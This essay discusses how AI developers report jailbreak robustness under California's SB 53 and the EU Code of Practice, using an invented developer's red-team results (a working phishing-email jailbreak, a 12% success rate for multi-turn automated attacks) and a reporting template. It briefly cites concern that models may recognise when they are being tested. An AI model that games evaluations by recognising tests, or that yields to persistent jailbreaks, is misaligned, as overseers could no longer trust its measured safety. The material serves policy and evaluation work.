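California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. The law defines catastrophic risk by events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so a jailbreak that helps people commit ordinary fraud will usually fall outside the definition.

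SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The prohibition could cover some overconfident claims about robustness, but the law gives no rule for deciding when an omission makes a true statement misleading. For example, a developer might report 1,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak but omit that testers spent 800 of those hours on an earlier version of the model. Lawyers could argue either way about whether that report is misleading.

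The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, deals with uncertainty more directly. Companies can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of the most serious risks, and to use safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking. They must also leave a safety margin for weaknesses in their tests and for attackers getting around the safeguards.

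Signatories send a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. The report must justify the decision to proceed and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Signatories must normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if they have reason to think the justification no longer holds. At the pace of the autumn's releases, a developer could replace a model twice before a six-month update was due.

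The Code allows a developer to state its risk estimate in numbers or words, and the public may see only a summary. Neither the Code nor SB 53 requires a developer to publish an interval around an attack success rate, the judge's error rates or the number of failed rounds. A developer could therefore meet its legal duties with a report that doesn't let outsiders work out how robust the system is.

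### One set of results written three ways

An invented developer tests the version of its system that it plans to release, with all filters on, against requests for help with cyberattacks. It gets four results:

- None of 300 static attacks, built from 30 templates, succeeds.
- Experts spend 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and find none.
- The experts find one narrow jailbreak, which gets the system to write phishing emails.
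- An automated attacker obtains prohibited help in 24 of 200 multi-turn conversations (12%).

A complacent report might read:

"Our system sets a new standard for robustness. It blocked 100% of known jailbreaks, and over 1,000 hours of expert testing uncovered no universal jailbreak. Testers identified one minor issue, which we are addressing. In extended conversations, the system remained safe in the overwhelming majority of cases."

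An alarmist report of the same tests might read:

"Experts have jailbroken the new system, and the vulnerability has not been fixed. One in eight users who keep trying can get help with a cyberattack. The company cannot rule out a universal jailbreak, and 26% of hackers could find one within 100 hours."

A calibrated report would be longer:

"In November 2026 we tested the release version of our system, with its filters on, against requests for help with cyberattacks. None of 300 prompts built from 30 published templates succeeded, and two people read every reply. If the correlation between prompts that share a template is 0.5, the 95% upper bound on the success rate for similar prompts is about 5.5%.

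"Ten experts spent 1,000 hours in total, and no more than 150 hours each, without finding a universal jailbreak. We estimate a 9% chance that an equally skilled team would find one in another 100 hours, with a 95% upper limit of 26%. They did find a way to make the system write phishing emails, and that method still works. The emails were no more convincing than those we got from two older public models."

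"An automated attacker that adapted to the system's replies made 200 different requests for prohibited help, each in a separate conversation of up to ten turns. It obtained that help in 24 conversations (12%, 95% interval 8% to 17%). Human reviewers confirmed all 24 successes and found no missed successes in a random sample of 60 of the other conversations. We did not test prompt injection, images or attackers who start a new conversation after a refusal."

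**"Blocked 100% of known jailbreaks"** is more accurately written as "none of 300 prompts built from 30 published templates succeeded". Nobody has a complete list of known jailbreaks, and 300 prompts from 30 templates provide much less evidence than 300 separate attacks. With so few replies, people can read them all more easily than they can estimate a judge's error rates.

**"Over 1,000 hours"** becomes a total with the longest individual effort, because ten short searches can miss an attack that one long search would find. The calibrated report adds a best estimate to the upper limit. If every hourly success rate was equally likely before the test, the chance that a team succeeds in the next h hours, after T hours without success, is

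h / (T + h) = 100 / 1,100 ≈ 9%.

Readers who see only the 26% upper limit may take it for the developer's estimate, while the 9% estimate alone would look too certain. A developer that gives weight to AISI's repeated successes against other systems should choose a higher estimate and explain why. If the experts had spent only 400 of the hours on the released version, the same calculations would give an estimate of 20% and an upper limit of 53%.

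The rewrite replaces "one minor issue" with a description of what the jailbreak produces and a comparison with other models, so readers can judge whether the issue is minor. It also replaces "which we are addressing" with "It still works", because "addressing" could mean anything from having finished a fix to not having started one.

"Experts have jailbroken the new system" is true of the phishing emails, but many readers will imagine that the experts got the system to help with any cyberattack they wanted.

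Reporting a 12% result as "one in eight users" changes the denominator. The 12% is a share of conversations in which a program sought prohibited help, and most users never do. "The overwhelming majority of cases" describes the other 88% but leaves out the number. Writing "24 of 200 conversations" avoids both errors.

The human check of 60 unflagged conversations limits how many successes the judge could have missed. By the rule of three, up to 5% of the 176 unflagged conversations, or about nine, could be missed successes, which would bring the total to 33 of 200, or 16.5%. The sentence about starting a new conversation matters even more, since an attacker who tries each request in three conversations could succeed on 12% to 32% of requests, depending on how much the requests differ in difficulty.

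**"26% of hackers could find one"** wrongly presents an upper limit on one skilled team's chance of finding one as the share of all hackers who could. Most hackers have neither the skill of the developer's experts nor 100 hours to spare.

The calibrated report is several times as long as the others, so it needs a headline that is also calibrated, such as "Published disguises failed, persistent conversations succeeded 12% of the time, and we estimate a 9% chance that a skilled team could find a universal jailbreak in 100 hours."

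### A short template

- *Claim.* The system and version, the attackers and their budget, and the behaviours that the safeguards should prevent.
- *Evidence.* The number of attempts and successes in every round, what the developer changed between rounds, who did the testing, and how often the judge was wrong.
- *Range.* A best estimate with a lower and upper value, and a list of the uncertainties that the range covers.
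- *What was not tested.* The attackers, types of input and versions of the system that nobody tried.
- *What would change the estimate.* Specific results or events, chosen before they happen.
- *Review date.* A calendar date, or the next change to the model or its filters if that comes first.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already includes something like the fifth item, but for a different danger, models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A robustness report could also specify what result would confirm such a worry and what the developer would then do.

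The invented developer could write: "If anyone finds a universal jailbreak, we will publish a new estimate within 14 days." Suppose an equally skilled team finds one after 250 more hours. There has now been one success in 1,250 hours, and under the same starting assumption the chance of another success in the next 100 hours is

1 − (1,250 / 1,350)² ≈ 14%.

The estimate rises from 9% to 14%, while the statement that nobody has found a universal jailbreak becomes false. Once the developer changes the filters to stop the new attack, the new version needs its own estimate.

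A document with a review date also needs a record of changes. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a change log. According to thezvi, OpenAI softened a passage in the card about AI self-improvement on launch day. A dated log entry with the old and new wording would let readers see whether a claim changed because of new evidence. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists updates to existing models and an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card for GPT-6.1 Terra. Each entry should state which of the original robustness results still apply.

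### Detail that could help attackers

Some details would help attackers. If a developer reports that long conversations work better than published disguises, people will try long conversations. But publishing a confidence interval, a judge's error rate or a review date doesn't help an attacker. Developers can usually publish the counts, budgets and success criteria that readers need to assess a claim, while withholding the text of the attack and the name of the filter that failed.

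Most details are easy to classify. The developer can publicly report what the phishing jailbreak produces and that it still works, without describing the method. It can give regulators and government testers the transcripts, the attack itself and an account of which safeguard failed. After fixing the flaw, it can publish a technical description by a date it set in advance. Without such a date, the details could easily stay secret permanently.

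SB 53 allows a developer to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The EU Code also lets companies leave material out of public summaries if publishing it would weaken their safeguards. These are sensible rules, but the public still has to trust that the summary matches the full report.

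An outside reviewer who has read both versions could confirm that they match. The developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of the full report, which is a short code calculated from the file. Altering the file changes the code, so if the report later becomes public, anyone can check that the developer hasn't rewritten it since publishing the hash. A hash doesn't show that the report was accurate, so it can't replace the reviewer. Fuller disclosure to regulators helps only if they have staff who can read the transcripts and repeat the tests.

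### Hedging and responsibility

Critics of hedged reports rightly object to phrases such as "may be vulnerable" and "cannot rule out". No later event can prove these phrases wrong, so a developer takes no risk by using them. If a report instead gives a 9% estimate with a date and a clear success criterion, readers can score it against what happens.

A safety report should state the release decision and who made it, because even a precise estimate doesn't show who accepted the risk. A developer could write, "Our chief safety officer approved the release on 1 December 2026. She judged a 9% chance acceptable because we can detect large-scale misuse and suspend the accounts within a day." Critics can then dispute the estimate, the claim about suspensions or the decision itself. If the developer later learns that suspensions take a week, everyone can see that a stated reason for the release no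 longer holds.

Developers should also make the same claim to every audience. According to thezvi's review of the Mythos 5.2 system card, the card treated Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research as not yet reached. The review says that a day after the release, Anthropic stated in an updated S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the US public, that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. The two statements may be consistent, since the card assessed the current model and the S-1 reflected the company's expectations, but someone who read only the card would have got a different impression.

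Lawyers may still advise a developer to avoid numbers, because a published 9% could become evidence in court if an attack succeeds. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith offers some protection against a charge of misleading the public, but not against every other kind of lawsuit. Lawmakers could extend that protection to forecasts whose evidence and method the developer has filed with a regulator. Developers would then have less reason to use vague wording that can't turn out wrong.
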